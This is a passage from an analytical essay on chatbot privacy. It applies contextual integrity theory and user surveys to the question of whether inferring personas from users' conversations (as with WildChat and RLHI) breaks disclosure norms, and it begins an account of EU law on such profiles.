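The norms for chatbots are also unsettled, so there may be nothing to compare a new practice with in the first stage of the test. Nissenbaum concedes that the relevant established norms may sometimes be impossible to find. In that case, she would describe the flow by its five parameters and go straight to the second stage. In 2011, she had already argued that society should work out norms for each online context, covering what websites may collect and who they may share it with, instead of relying on notice and consent.

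When the analysis goes straight to the second stage, no established norm creates a presumption against the company, so the result depends entirely on how someone weighs interests and purposes. Comparisons with older relationships give only partial guidance. A secretary should remember how Dana likes her letters, and a doctor should keep her symptoms in confidence, but an assistant does some of the work of both. Surveys can show what users expect, but expectations can change simply because companies have profiled people for so long, and that wouldn't make the practice right.

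Another problem is how AI researchers use the theory. In *Position: Contextual Integrity is Inadequately Applied to Language Models*, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu examine nine studies that claim to apply it and find that only one uses its definition of privacy. The other eight measure whether a model leaks sensitive facts, shares more than a task needs, or complies with the law. Most of the nine also treat a "context" as a particular task, without considering the wider purposes that give the norms their moral weight.

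These substitutes can give the wrong answer. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu point out that photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate the stranger's privacy. Counting leaks is also a poor way to judge inference. A system that worked out Dana's illness would get a perfect score if it never mentioned the illness, but might lose points if it told her doctor at her request.

Researchers do need something they can measure, and Shvartzshnaider and Duddu say the earlier studies still have value. Yang and colleagues' experiment with scattered clues, for instance, is useful whatever one thinks about norms. But few people seem to question the theory itself. *The danger of contextual integrity* reports that a review of scientists who discuss the theory found "various levels of comprehension, but no dissenters".

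Even researchers who use all five parameters can lose sight of the norms. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Aligning Personalized Conversational Recommendation Agents with Users' Privacy Preferences*, propose an assistant that learns how each user feels about privacy. It would choose the action *a\** as follows:

*a\** = the action *a* with the highest expected value of *R*_user(*C*, *a*)

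Here *C* describes the situation by the five parameters, and *R*_user is how much the user would like the action in that situation. The assistant estimates *R*_user from the user's past feedback because it can't observe it directly. Zhang and colleagues want the assistant to understand the usual norms too, but the formula maximises only the user's preferences. If Dana got tired of privacy questions and started accepting everything, the assistant would infer that she didn't mind.

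## What do users expect to happen to what they tell a chatbot?

In studies so far, users were on average fairly comfortable with a chatbot using the information they shared to help them, but much less comfortable with anyone outside the service receiving that information. Many had little idea what the chatbot kept or could infer. These studies are some of the best evidence available because the norms for chatbots are unsettled.

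### What people think a chatbot knows

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China about assistants' memory features. Some thought an assistant remembered things only within a single conversation. Others thought their chats went into the model's training data, and one worried about this. Several said they didn't know, including an AI researcher who had never used the feature. Assistants differ and ChatGPT's memory has changed several times, so some of these beliefs may once have been correct.

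In *Biased or Personalized?* (2026), a study of how personalisation affects the software ChatGPT writes, 15 of 20 users knew that information could pass between conversations. Only 12 were familiar with features such as Memory or Temporary Chat. Some liked ChatGPT to remember a software project but were less comfortable with it keeping personal information across unrelated conversations.

People are also poor at predicting what a model can infer. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) gave 240 adults in the United States four short texts each and asked which of eight traits, such as age, income or occupation, a model could infer from each one. Every text revealed one trait. On average, participants identified it in 1.9 of the four texts, compared with 1.6 expected from random guessing. Only 8% got all four right, compared with about 3% expected from guessing, and 14% missed all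 four, roughly the same as expected from guessing.

Location was the easiest trait to spot, at 67%, and occupation the hardest, at 21%. In one text, the writer said they had been more respected for driving people around since turning 30, and a model could infer that the writer was a taxi driver. Frequent chatbot users did no better than people who rarely used chatbots.

Wang and colleagues told participants to look for clues, which made the test easier than real life in one way. The test was also slightly unfair, because it counted a comment about finally mastering the laundry as revealing that the writer was single, and someone who missed that may just not share the stereotype. But each text was short and stood alone, while a persona draws on many chats. It is probably even harder for Dana to foresee what her visa question will reveal when combined with a budget she hasn't written yet.

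### Sharing chats with other organisations

*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 300 ChatGPT users in the United States. 82% rated their chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, though only 22% chose "highly sensitive". Respondents considered chats more sensitive than emails or social media posts, about as sensitive as their browsing history, and less sensitive than phone calls, text messages or their state of health.

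Each person then read 30 short scenarios in which someone shared their ChatGPT conversations with another organisation. The researchers randomly varied seven details:

- who received the chats
- where the recipient was based
- what the recipient wanted them for
- which chats it received
- whether anyone had asked or told the user
- whether the chats were anonymised
- whether identifying details had been removed

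People generally disapproved of the scenarios. On scales from 0 to 100, their ratings averaged 37.6 for appropriateness and 67.3 for concern.

| Change to the scenario | Effect on appropriateness, in points | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tells the user, instead of asking first | −4.2 | ±1.5 |
| Somebody tells the user, instead of asking first | −0.4 | ±1.4 |
| Identifying details stay in | −2.0 | ±1.2 |
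| The chats are not anonymised | −1.4 | ±1.1 |
| A big tech company gets them, instead of a hospital | +1.3 | ±2.1 |
| An insurance company gets them, instead of a hospital | +0.3 | ±2.2 |
| They are for personalised advertising, instead of improving people's experience of AI | −0.7 | ±2.3 |

People's ratings fell most when the user was not told. Tran and colleagues emphasise consent, but people rated informing the user roughly as highly as asking first, so the result is better evidence that people want to be told than that they want a choice.

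The other two safeguards helped a little. Because the researchers varied them separately, some scenarios described "anonymised" chats that still contained identifying details, which may have confused people and weakened both effects. Together, the three safeguards raised scores by about 7.5 points. Even with all three, sharing chats with a hospital scored only 41, below the neutral point of 50.

Tran and colleagues conclude that users care more about safeguards than about who receives their chats. The numbers support this only in part. Failing to tell the user clearly mattered more than replacing a hospital with a tech company. But given the margins of error, that replacement could matter as much as anonymisation does. (They also report that it made no difference whether the recipient was in the United States, the EU or China, but the appropriateness figures they print for location duplicate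 two of those for recipients, apparently by mistake.)

The format may also have hidden some real differences. Each person gave 60 ratings of very similar paragraphs, and half of them finished the survey within 17.5 minutes. Some probably skimmed, which would shrink every effect in the table.

### Looking at inferences from one's own chats

Monteiro and colleagues had 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States rate 215 inferences drawn from their own chat histories, about 12 each. Each person chose half of their inferences because those stood out, and the researchers' inference tool selected the rest for their apparent sensitivity.

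Average comfort was about 4 out of 5, and people felt more curious than upset. One compared the result to a journal. However, 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. The selection favoured striking and sensitive inferences, so a random one might have scored higher. But comfort may also have been higher because people enjoyed the tool's novelty and were not looking at a profile that a company had made.

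Surprise made a big difference to how people felt about an intrusive inference:

| How people rated the inference | Number | Average comfort, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither intrusive nor surprising | 82 | 4.82 |
| Intrusive but not surprising | 12 | 3.17 |
| Intrusive and surprising | 23 | 1.74 |

The last two groups are small, but the interviews help explain the gap. Someone who remembers telling ChatGPT about an illness understands where the information came from. When an inference is unexpected, people wonder how the system made it, who might use it and what else the system could infer. One woman didn't dispute the inference that she might be socially isolated, but she hadn't realised that her earlier chats could lead to it.

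People judged 166 of the inferences accurate but thought 23 of those (14%) were not worth the system knowing. The most common complaint, from 12 of the 18, was that the tool had merged parts of their lives they kept separate. One person used ChatGPT mainly for work and didn't want it to remember family or emotional matters. Others couldn't see the point of an inference, such as a woman who agreed with a description of how she planned things but didn't see why a chatbot would need it.

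Inaccurate inferences bothered people more often than accurate ones. Users judged about 34 of the 215 inferences inaccurate, and 22 of those made them uncomfortable, compared with 15 of the 166 accurate ones. Some mistakes occurred because the tool didn't account for why a person had typed something. One participant had pasted in a job description, and the tool treated a detail from it as a fact about them. Another had brainstormed ideas about acting for a course, and the tool listed acting as an interest.

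Participants also rated their comfort with three uses of each inference. Comfort averaged 3.75 when the company running the chatbot used the inference to improve future conversations, 2.58 when advertisers used it to choose adverts, and 2.34 when outside tools used it to act on the user's behalf. Even the nine people with strong privacy concerns averaged 3.56 for the chatbot company. Participants said they had chosen to deal with that company and got something in return, which wasn't true of the advertisers or outside tools.

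Comfort with the chatbot company using an inference also varied by type, averaging 4.17 for inferences about interests but 3.11 for those about relationships. Each question paired one recipient with one use, so these figures don't separate people's concern about who had the inference from their concern about what it was for.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Tran and colleagues found that the recipient hardly mattered, while Monteiro and colleagues found a large difference between recipients. The main reason is probably that they compared different ones. In every scenario that Tran and colleagues wrote, the chats had already gone to another organisation. Monteiro and colleagues compared the company running the chatbot with outsiders. When their participants compared two kinds of outsider, advertisers and tools, they gave both the same rating for 137 of the 215 inferences. (About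 half of them found the idea of a tool that acts for them too abstract to tell apart from advertising.)

Another part of the larger survey supports this explanation. Tran and colleagues asked whether people would give chatbots access to their chat history in exchange for more personalised answers. On average, people leaned towards yes, at 62.9 out of 100. They were less willing to share other kinds of data, averaging 34.9 for search history, 21.4 for data and apps on their devices and 16.6 for email. Offering a subscription worth $200 a month made little difference. The paper's summary says that users "uniformly rejected" trading personal data for better services, which refers to these other kinds of data and not to chat history.

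If we convert the ratings from the smaller study to the same 0–100 scale, the two studies look quite similar:

| Who uses the information | Tran and colleagues | Monteiro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot, to improve its answers | 63 | 69 |
| Outsiders | 38, across all scenarios | 40 for advertisers, 34 for tools |

The match is partly coincidental, because one study asked about willingness and appropriateness and the other about comfort. They also differed in whether they asked about whole conversations or single inferences. But both suggest that people distinguish mainly between the service they are using and everyone else.

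Other differences between the studies probably matter too. People in the larger survey had to imagine an organisation getting their chats, with no obvious benefit to themselves. People in the smaller study could judge whether a particular inference was useful, and they tended to be more comfortable with those they found useful (correlation 0.61).

The samples also differed. Monteiro and colleagues' 18 participants were fairly young and rated their familiarity with AI at 4.3 out of 5, and 15 of them used chatbots daily. They had also agreed to let a research tool read their chats, which very private people might have refused to do. The 300 people in the other survey are a better guide to ordinary users, although men, Democrats and graduates were overrepresented relative to the American population. The smaller study is more useful for learning why people object than for estimating how many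 do.

### Telling the assistant and telling the company

Users' expectations may depend on more than whether information stays with the service or reaches outsiders. Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026), in *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States about what they told assistants. Many told the assistants what they needed without naming a condition. One blind participant asked for text without asterisks because they used a screen reader. Another participant had told ChatGPT about using a wheelchair but had never given a diagnosis, because it didn't seem necessary.

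Six of the 12 participants said it was easier to tell an assistant about their disability than to tell people, because an assistant doesn't judge. One had told rideshare drivers about being blind and then seen them cancel the trip. Three others told assistants less than they would tell a person they trusted, because they were thinking of the company that stores the chats.

Taheri and colleagues argue that the two groups had similar norms but applied them to different recipients. Their interpretation rests on a few interviews, but it could explain some odd survey results. They cite a 2026 survey by the American Foundation for the Blind in which 60% of respondents preferred an AI reader to a human for sensitive documents if it neither saved nor shared the images. Only 17% of disabled respondents preferred the AI if a technology company would receive the images. Someone who says they are happy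 to tell a chatbot about their health may therefore not have considered the company that runs it.

Seven participants welcomed memory because it saved them from repeating themselves, which matters a lot to someone who types slowly. But the assistant also brought up remembered details where they didn't belong. One participant had mentioned that caregivers prepared things in the morning. After that, whenever the assistant suggested a glass of water before bed, it added a reminder to have a caregiver loosen the bottle cap. When the same person asked about going to dinner with a friend, the assistant said the place didn't fit their diet. Another participant researched a question for a client, and the assistant recorded the client's details as the participant's own.

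Two participants judged such reminders by their relevance to the current task. One also wanted the assistant to explain which earlier statement it was using and why. Users would find it hard to settle relevance in advance, since they can't list every future conversation in which a fact will matter. Eight people discussed a setting for whether to remember each message, and four of them didn't want one.

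Five participants were more willing to let a company reuse their information if it wasn't tied to their identity and served a shared purpose, such as research. In Tran and colleagues' survey, however, respondents rated research no better than advertising. People may care more about purpose when they have time to discuss it than when they are rating dozens of scenarios, but five people are too few to establish this.

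### Saying one thing and doing another

The people Tran and colleagues surveyed worried about the privacy of their ChatGPT conversations (63.6 out of 100) and doubted that their chats would stay private (40.0). Yet 47% had discussed health with ChatGPT, 35% their finances and 27% their mental health. Researchers call this kind of gap between attitudes and behaviour the privacy paradox.

Some of the gap is easy to explain. Someone can reasonably want help with a rash and still object to an insurer reading about it. People may also accept a risk they dislike because the help is worth it, as several of Monteiro and colleagues' participants said they did.

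Attention probably explains some of the rest. In Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo's *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), ten computer science students did tasks such as drafting emails with a copy of ChatGPT, without being told that the study was about privacy. In the first session, they concentrated on the work and showed little concern for privacy. In the second, an on-screen panel pointed out names, addresses and similar details before each message was sent, and the students did more to protect them. The panel always appeared in the second session and the information was not the students' own, so the study doesn't show how large the effect would be in ordinary use. But it suggests that people may type sensitive details because they are concentrating on a task, even if they care about privacy.

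People's general statements about privacy are also a weak guide to what they will accept in a particular case. *PrivacySIM* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) gave language models information about 1,000 people from five earlier studies, including Tran and colleagues', and had them predict each person's answers to questions about sharing data. The best model was right only 40.4% of the time, and general privacy attitudes were often not the most useful information. The low accuracy partly reflects the models' limits, and many of the decisions they predicted were themselves survey answers. Still, a company shouldn't assume that a user who seems relaxed about privacy will accept any particular use of their chats.

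### Does comfort show that there is a norm?

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu warn in *Position* that AI researchers often treat the individual preferences reported in surveys as norms, which are what people are entitled to expect of each other. They think surveys are only a starting point. A majority could be comfortable with a practice that seriously harms a few people.

Comfort is also weak evidence when people don't know what they are accepting. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that most users can't predict what a model will infer, so a user who has never seen an inference about themselves can hardly have approved of it. Monteiro and colleagues' ratings are better in this respect because people saw the inferences before rating them. But each person saw only about 12, whereas a company could keep hundreds and combine them.

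Continued use is even weaker evidence. Dana may keep using her assistant because she approves of its memory, because she doesn't know it has one, or because she needs help with her visa form and can't afford a lawyer. One of Taheri and colleagues' blind participants was careful about what they told assistants, but pointed out that they could turn to a sighted spouse or a paid interpreting service instead. People without such help may use an assistant despite their objections. These studies also recruited mostly current users, so they include few people who avoid chatbots for privacy reasons.

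Objections from people who like the product are more persuasive. Monteiro and colleagues' participants were keen users who had just enjoyed seeing what a model could infer about them, and on average they still didn't want advertisers to use those inferences. Some of their other discomfort might fade if companies showed users the inferences, because they would no longer surprise them. But it probably wouldn't disappear, since people were much less comfortable with intrusive inferences than with harmless ones even when they had expected them.

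## Does inferring a persona break the norms under which users disclosed information?

Inferring a persona often breaks the norms under which users disclosed information, but how much that matters depends on what the persona contains and who uses it. Dana's assistant breaks hardly any norm if it infers that she likes short emails and writes them that way. The company would break several if it inferred that she is ill and told an advertiser.

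Contextual integrity compares a new practice with an established flow of information. When Dana asks for help with a sick note, she is both the subject and the sender, and the company running the assistant is the recipient. The information is whatever the note needs, and the transmission principle is that the company uses it to help her write the note. Five uses of a persona depart from this flow in different ways, though the user is the subject in all of them. In the first, people gave their chats to a research project, so the comparison starts from the project's terms.

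| Case | Sender | Recipient | Information type | Transmission principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers infer personas from a public chat dataset | No clear sender | Unchanged, since users agreed to publication | From separate chats to a description of one person | From anonymous publication to linkage |
| A company trains on its own users' histories | No clear sender | Unchanged | From details of a task to a description | From helping this user to improving a product for everyone |
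| An assistant uses a persona only to answer the same user | No clear sender | Unchanged | From details of a task to a description | From helping with one task to helping with later ones |
| A company infers something for safety, such as age | No clear sender | Unchanged | From details of a task to a trait the user may not have stated | From helping on request to checking the user unasked |
| A company passes a persona to advertisers or outside tools | The company | New | From details of a task to a description | From helping the user to serving someone else, or acting elsewhere |

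The information type changes in every row, because a description of a person is different from a request for help. But this change departs from the norms of disclosure only if an evaluator treats inferring a fact like receiving it, as Nissenbaum proposed in 2019. An evaluator who counts only transfers between parties would find a clear problem only in the last row.

### What WildChat's users agreed to

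WildChat, the dataset behind RLHI, is a good test case because its users agreed to fairly specific terms. Ai2, the research institute that hosts the dataset, offered them free use of two OpenAI models, without requiring an account, in exchange for their chat histories.

Before they could start, users had to agree twice to have their chats collected, used in research and published. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) quotes the second and clearer pop-up: "By clicking OK, I agree that my data may be published or shared." Zhao and colleagues describe this consent as an opt-in to the anonymous collection of chats and request headers, the technical details a browser sends with each message.

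The published data included hashed IP addresses, estimated locations and request headers. Zhao and colleagues had warned that someone might combine such details to link a person's chats, but sorting the data by hashed IP address alone groups the chats roughly by person.

### How researchers linked the chats

The same team had listed linkage as a risk, but in 2024 they released a public search tool for the dataset that makes it easy. *WildVis* (Deng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes the tool, in which clicking on a code lists every chat from that address. In one demonstration, the team maps a single user's chats and finds that most concern coding or writing emails. In another, they search for chats that mention a visa officer, follow one code and conclude that the user probably works for an immigration firm and has disclosed clients' sensitive information. They explain that the codes protect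 privacy while still letting researchers study one user's chats together.

Zhang, Kim and Deng (2025) went further in *From Chat Logs to Collective Insights*. They created user IDs from addresses and headers, roughly the combination the original warning described. Deng worked on both projects. They kept users with at least ten interactions and had a model label the topics of their chats.

Gupta and colleagues even linked different addresses, treating two codes from the same state as one person if their prompts were very similar. This reduced 12,947 codes to an estimated 10,082 users. They then described types of heavy user, such as people who request versions of the same story for months. About 10% of the English chats in their data were sexually explicit.

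Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) grouped conversations in a later and larger release of WildChat by code, after removing codes that probably belonged to shared networks. That left about 2.5 million conversations from 1.8 million codes, an average of 1.4 each, so most codes had only one conversation and linkage revealed nothing more about them. Some codes came from automated traffic. Hicke and Tomlinson also warn that their method can split one person into several users or merge several people into one.

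A chat can be traced to its writer even without a name or an account. In *Developing Story* (2024), Brigham, Gao and colleagues traced 78 WildChat conversations to two news agencies by matching the model's drafts to 111 published articles. One conversation included a source's phone number and details of their children's health. The WildChat team removed the conversations from the public dataset after the researchers reported them.

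Deng and colleagues nevertheless describe searching for a sentence quoted in the study and finding the chat it came from. They then clicked on the chat's code, which listed all 15 of that user's chats that the study had analysed. They may have done this before the removal. Either way, a researcher who quotes one WildChat message word for word may give readers a way to find that person's other chats.

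Removing identifiers beforehand protected users less than it might seem. Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024), in *Trust No Bot*, ran a second detection tool on 5,000 WildChat conversations and found identifiers in over 70% of queries. That figure overstates the danger because the tool also counted fictional characters, names of organisations and some computer code, but the researchers did find a real passport number.

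### Does agreeing to publication cover a profile?

People who let strangers publish their chats should expect readers to draw conclusions from them. A critic who reads two essays by the same author and describes the author's style does nothing wrong. RLHI similarly inferred personas from users' chats, and it did so for research, a purpose WildChat's users had accepted.

Gupta and colleagues rely partly on this argument. They wonder how many users read or understood the agreement, but they think users' explicit consent and the public's need to know how people use AI justify their study. They didn't ask their university's ethics board for approval because the data were already public.

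But an essayist signs both essays, whereas WildChat's users did not sign their chats, and the project attached the codes that link their visits. Someone who asked about a rash in May and a divorce in July, without an account, had little reason to expect that the two chats would be linked. Ai2 itself says that anonymity might have encouraged conversations that users would avoid on a site that required registration. If so, anonymity was one of the conditions under which they spoke, and linking their chats weakens it.

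This reply doesn't settle the matter, because "my data" is a broad phrase, and a user who knew how internet addresses work could have guessed that researchers might group the chats. People also usually understand anonymity to mean that nobody learns their name, and RLHI didn't involve looking for names. Most importantly, these users had accepted a much larger exposure than a persona, since a stranger learns far more from reading the chat about the rash than from reading "prefers short answers".

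So the consent clearly covers publishing the chats and studying them one at a time, but it is doubtful whether it covers profiling their author. It can't cover other people, such as the journalist's source or the immigration firm's clients. They have a strong complaint about the publication of those chats, but a weaker one about personas, which seldom mention them.

Consent to an ordinary assistant's terms is weaker still, because people usually give it once, before they have typed anything. Zaman and Garimella found that, on average, the first half of a ChatGPT history contained 52.2% of the messages their model flagged as personal. People therefore keep disclosing personal information at a fairly steady rate long after they accept the terms.

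### The same company, and nobody reading

Companies that profile their own users can also argue that the information never reaches anyone new. Dana told the company about her pharmacy costs, and that information is still with the same company. The surveys give this argument some support, since people were much more comfortable with the service using their information than with outsiders using it.

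A single company can play several roles. If one firm owned a clinic and a recruitment agency, patients would object if the agency looked at their medical files, even though the files never left the firm. A general-purpose assistant is similar because it may help a user with her health one day and her job the next. This objection is much weaker for style preferences. A doctor, a secretary and an accountant could all know that someone likes short letters without breaking any norm of their work.

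A company can also say that no human reads the chats. Spam filters process almost everyone's email, and few people feel that someone has read it. If software processes Dana's budget, records "prefers short drafts" and keeps nothing else, it is hard to say what she has lost.

The defence that nobody reads the chats fails when the software's conclusions affect how a company treats someone. A lender's system can refuse Dana a loan without any employee learning why. The claim is also often untrue, at least in research. Jin and colleagues had ten people judge 50 turns each from real WildChat conversations, apparently with the users' personas in view, and Gupta and colleagues read 300 conversations themselves to check their model's labels. Still, the absence of a human reader matters somewhat, as it did to several of Taheri and colleagues' interviewees.

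### Style preferences can reveal other things

RLHI's prompt covers only how a user likes the assistant to respond, and most of the preferences it yields are ordinary. In a sample of 5,000 WildChat users, 84.5% seemed to prefer a serious, formal tone and 77.1% a clear structure. A persona with only those two preferences would fit most people, so it would expose almost nothing. It would also be of little use, because a developer could make every reply formal and well structured without reading anyone's history.

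Personas are more useful for people with unusual preferences, but those preferences can also reveal more about them. For example, "prefers text without asterisks" is a preference about style, but an informed reader could infer from it that the user is blind and relies on a screen reader. A request for very simple English may suggest that someone is an immigrant or has a learning disability.

Most unusual preferences don't hint at anything sensitive. Jin and colleagues mention users who keep asking for analogies, and few people would mind a stranger knowing that about them. A developer could also check personas and remove the few entries that do hint at something sensitive. Restricting personas to style is therefore a safeguard, provided somebody checks that it works.

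### Benefits, and norms that nobody has settled

WildChat's users got free access to GPT-4 in return for their chats. The personas later inferred from those chats helped train a model that these users may never use. When a company trains on its users' histories, most of the benefit also goes to other people. The benefit clearly goes to the person described only when an assistant uses the persona to answer that same person.

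One reply is that benefits belong in the second stage of the test. An employer benefits from seeing medical records, but that doesn't make the disclosure normal. This reply is less convincing when the benefit is the purpose of the relationship. A doctor doesn't need to justify remembering a patient's allergy, because that is part of the job. People use assistants to get help, so remembering how they like to be helped may be part of an assistant's job too.

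The argument that norms for chatbots are too unsettled for anyone to break doesn't work well for WildChat, because the project set out terms and told users that it would collect their chats anonymously. Research on people also has much older norms about respecting the terms of their consent.

The sceptic has a better point about the other uses of personas, where an evaluator has to rely mainly on the second stage.

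A practice also doesn't become a norm just because researchers or companies adopt it. At least five groups have grouped WildChat conversations by user, and Hicke and Tomlinson cite two more studies that did the same. This shows what researchers consider normal, but the people whose chats they grouped had no part in deciding that.

### The case that personas break a norm

The best argument against personas is that people rely on the separation between their conversations. Dana can tell her doctor about her illness, her landlord about her money and her lawyer about her visa. Even if she keeps none of this secret, none of them has the whole picture unless they pool what they know. Inferring a persona pools what a user said in separate conversations, and most of Monteiro and colleagues' participants complained about this pooling.

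A rough calculation shows how much a whole history differs from a single chat. In the sample that Mireshghallah and colleagues labelled, 4.1% of conversations touched on healthcare. If a share *q* of conversations concerns a topic, and each conversation is independent of the others, the chance that a history of *n* conversations includes the topic at least once is:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

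With *q* at 4.1%, the chance is 12% for three conversations (RLHI's minimum), 34% for ten and 98% for a hundred (its maximum). The real figures are probably lower, because people who ask about health tend to ask repeatedly, which leaves more histories without any such question. Some health questions also aren't about the user's own health. But a model that reads long histories to learn about style will still often read something medical.

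The argument has several weak points. It assumes that inferring something is much like being told it, which Mainz would reject if the company obtained the chats legitimately. It is also weaker for people with accounts, who can usually scroll through their old chats and so know that the company keeps them together, even if they don't expect anyone to combine them. And there seems to be no published evidence that a persona has harmed anyone in WildChat or that any of its users have objected. Few could object, since they would have to find out about the research and recognise themselves in it.

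Errors in linking conversations to a user reduce the exposure, but they don't help justify profiling, because a persona that describes no particular person is no use for personalisation.

### What a persona gains and what it costs

In the second stage, the benefits must be large enough to justify departing from the norms. RLHI provides one of the few direct measurements of these benefits on real users' conversations, a 3.4-point gain in overall win rate.

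A breakdown in the paper's appendix makes the gain look less certain. On the first message of a conversation, the model trained with personas had a win rate of 50.3%, and the model trained without them had 50.6%. The whole gain came from later messages, where the win rates were 51.7% and 46.8%. One would expect a persona to help most at the start, before the user has said anything about how they want to be answered. Chance may explain some of this pattern.

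Richer profiles such as PersonaMem-v2's may help more, but the evidence for them comes from simulated users.

The harm a persona can do depends on what it contains. If a style preference is wrong, Dana gets longer emails than she wanted and can ask for shorter ones. If her religion or sex is wrong, she may get unsuitable advice and never learn why. A correct guess about her health can do more damage than a wrong one if it reaches her employer.

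The measured gain came from personas about style, so it supports only that kind of inference, and a company can't cite it to justify inferring users' illnesses or beliefs.

### Researchers using public chats

Linking WildChat users' conversations and inferring personas from them probably departs from the norms under which the users wrote them. In RLHI's case, the departure seems small enough to excuse, because the chats were already public, the personas concerned style, and nobody tried to name the users. But Jin and colleagues don't discuss consent or report checking the personas for sensitive details, which makes it a close call.

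The verdict would change if researchers published the personas, inferred health or sexuality, or tried to identify anyone. Gupta and colleagues' work on fiction is harder to excuse. Its subject is of real public interest, and most of its results are totals that expose nobody, but it also prints successive versions of one user's story with dates and times, which readers could search for in the public data. The researchers could have made the same point with an altered example.

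Dataset publishers could avoid much of the problem by asking users separately whether researchers may link their chats. For users who refused, the publishers could give each conversation a new random code. For users who agreed, style personas would raise little objection.

### A company training on its users' histories

Jin and colleagues hope their method will be used in a deployed assistant that keeps learning from its own users, and they expect major gains from this. The terms under which those users share information are less clear than they were for WildChat users. People who ask for help with a letter don't normally expect the company to describe them and use the description to improve a product for others.

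On present evidence, a company shouldn't infer personas across users' conversations by default. The gain is small and uncertain, and Kleine Buening and colleagues got some improvement from users' replies without linking conversations. The practice would be acceptable if the company used only style personas, told users plainly and let them refuse without losing the service. A much larger benefit, confirmed by real users, would strengthen the case, but the company would still need to tell them.

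Two findings suggest that companies could read less than they do. For the version of RLHI that uses people's complaints, training on a few interactions from each of 1,268 people worked better than training on the same amount of data from ten people, so a company might need only a few chats from each person. Hicke and Tomlinson followed 11,905 users of Microsoft's Copilot over six months and found that the kinds of tasks they brought and the way they wrote changed very little. The study didn't cover users' preferences about replies, but if those are equally stable, a company has less reason to keep reading new chats.

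The Copilot study is also a useful comparison because it linked long histories without producing a persona of anyone. Microsoft's own reviewers approved it, software first removed personal details, and every published figure combined more than 200 users. This is a reasonable way to learn about users in general, but it can't personalise replies, so it doesn't show that a company could make personas equally safe.

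### An assistant using a persona for the same user

This case is the easiest to defend because the recipient is the same, the person described benefits, and the purpose is close to the original one. If the assistant remembers that Dana likes official terms explained in plain words, it breaks no norm she would be likely to recognise.

The answer changes when the persona carries sensitive information from one part of Dana's life to another. Relevance alone isn't enough to decide what an assistant should use. If Dana asks for help explaining a missed deadline to her manager, her illness is highly relevant, but she may strongly prefer to keep it out of the email. KC and colleagues therefore argue that a system should track the setting in which it learned something and restrict its later use of that information accordingly.

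A persona that Dana can't see or delete is also harder to defend, even if it only affects her own replies, because she can't tell whether it covers more than style. But if she asks the assistant to remember her illness when it helps with work, using it that way becomes appropriate.

### Inference for safety

When OpenAI estimates whether a ChatGPT user is under 18, it uses people's behaviour for a purpose they didn't ask for. This departs from the norms under which they disclosed information, but shopkeepers who sell alcohol make a similar judgment. They look at the customer's face and ask for identification if in doubt, and most people accept this because it protects children. Under Nissenbaum's theory, an information flow can be appropriate without the subject's consent if it serves important purposes.

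Unlike a shopkeeper judging a customer's age, though, a company that estimates age from chats draws on private material. The estimate is easier to justify if it relies first on less revealing signals, such as account age, and produces only the answer the company needs. Dana's chats might reveal her age, illness and religion, but a system that has to decide whether she is an adult needs to record only that she is one.

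The justification would fail if the company kept the other inferences, used the estimate to sell things or made mistakes that people couldn't easily correct. It would also fail if the system barely worked, because then users would bear the intrusion for little protection.

A good purpose doesn't excuse sending an inference about someone to the wrong people. The Samaritans' Radar app sent alerts to people who followed the distressed person on Twitter. The charity might have faced less anger if the alerts had gone to a trained counsellor, although the distressed users still wouldn't have asked for help.

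### Passing a persona to advertisers or outside tools

Onward transfer is the clearest violation, because the recipient, the information and the transmission principle all change. This conclusion doesn't depend on any disputed view of inference, since the company sends information to another party. Monteiro and colleagues' participants were also least comfortable with this kind of use.

A company can choose which adverts each user sees and give advertisers only aggregate figures, as OpenAI says it does. This is much better than handing over a persona, but it may still reveal some of what the company inferred. Suppose a grocer pays to reach people who seem to be fasting, and Dana clicks on the advert. The grocer now has reason to think that the visitor to its site is fasting, even though the company never sent it her profile.

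Less obvious transfers can occur through the website itself. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) describes a way to detect what chatbot sites send to other companies whose code runs on their pages. The method checks separately for content, such as a prompt, a chat's title or a keyword like "pregnancy test", and for signs of identity, such as a name, an email address or a cookie. Either is less revealing without the other, and a persona attached to an account combines them.

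The harm may also appear only after several transfers, as it did for the cancer survivor with the insurance form. KC and colleagues call such a harm "compositional", because it results from all the steps together, even though each is lawful by itself. An assistant, a booking tool and an insurer could form a similar chain, and a review of any one of them might find nothing wrong. So a company that passes on a persona can't judge the transfer only by what the first recipient promises.

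The answer is different when Dana asks for the transfer and knows what it includes. If she tells her assistant to book a restaurant that serves dinner after sunset, the booking tool needs the time and perhaps the menu, but not the fact that she is fasting, let alone the rest of her persona.

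## What does the law require of profiles inferred from conversations?

EU law treats a persona as personal data, so a company needs a legal basis to write one, and Dana can demand to see it. In the United States, her rights depend mainly on which state she lives in, and California's rules come closest to the EU's. Neither the EU nor the United States bans personas, but both have stricter rules for sensitive information, and EU courts apply those rules even to facts that a reader would have to infer.

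### Why a persona counts as personal data

The main EU law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR; *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016). It defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their health, finances, behaviour or personal preferences. Even a style persona such as "Prefers short, formal drafts" describes a personal preference, so writing one is profiling.

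Guesses about a person also count as personal data. In *Nowak* (C-434/16), a 2017 case about an exam script, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that personal data can include opinions and assessments of a person. Turning a persona into a vector does not change this. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) explains that information can relate to someone even if only machines can read it, and even if a model inferred it incorrectly.

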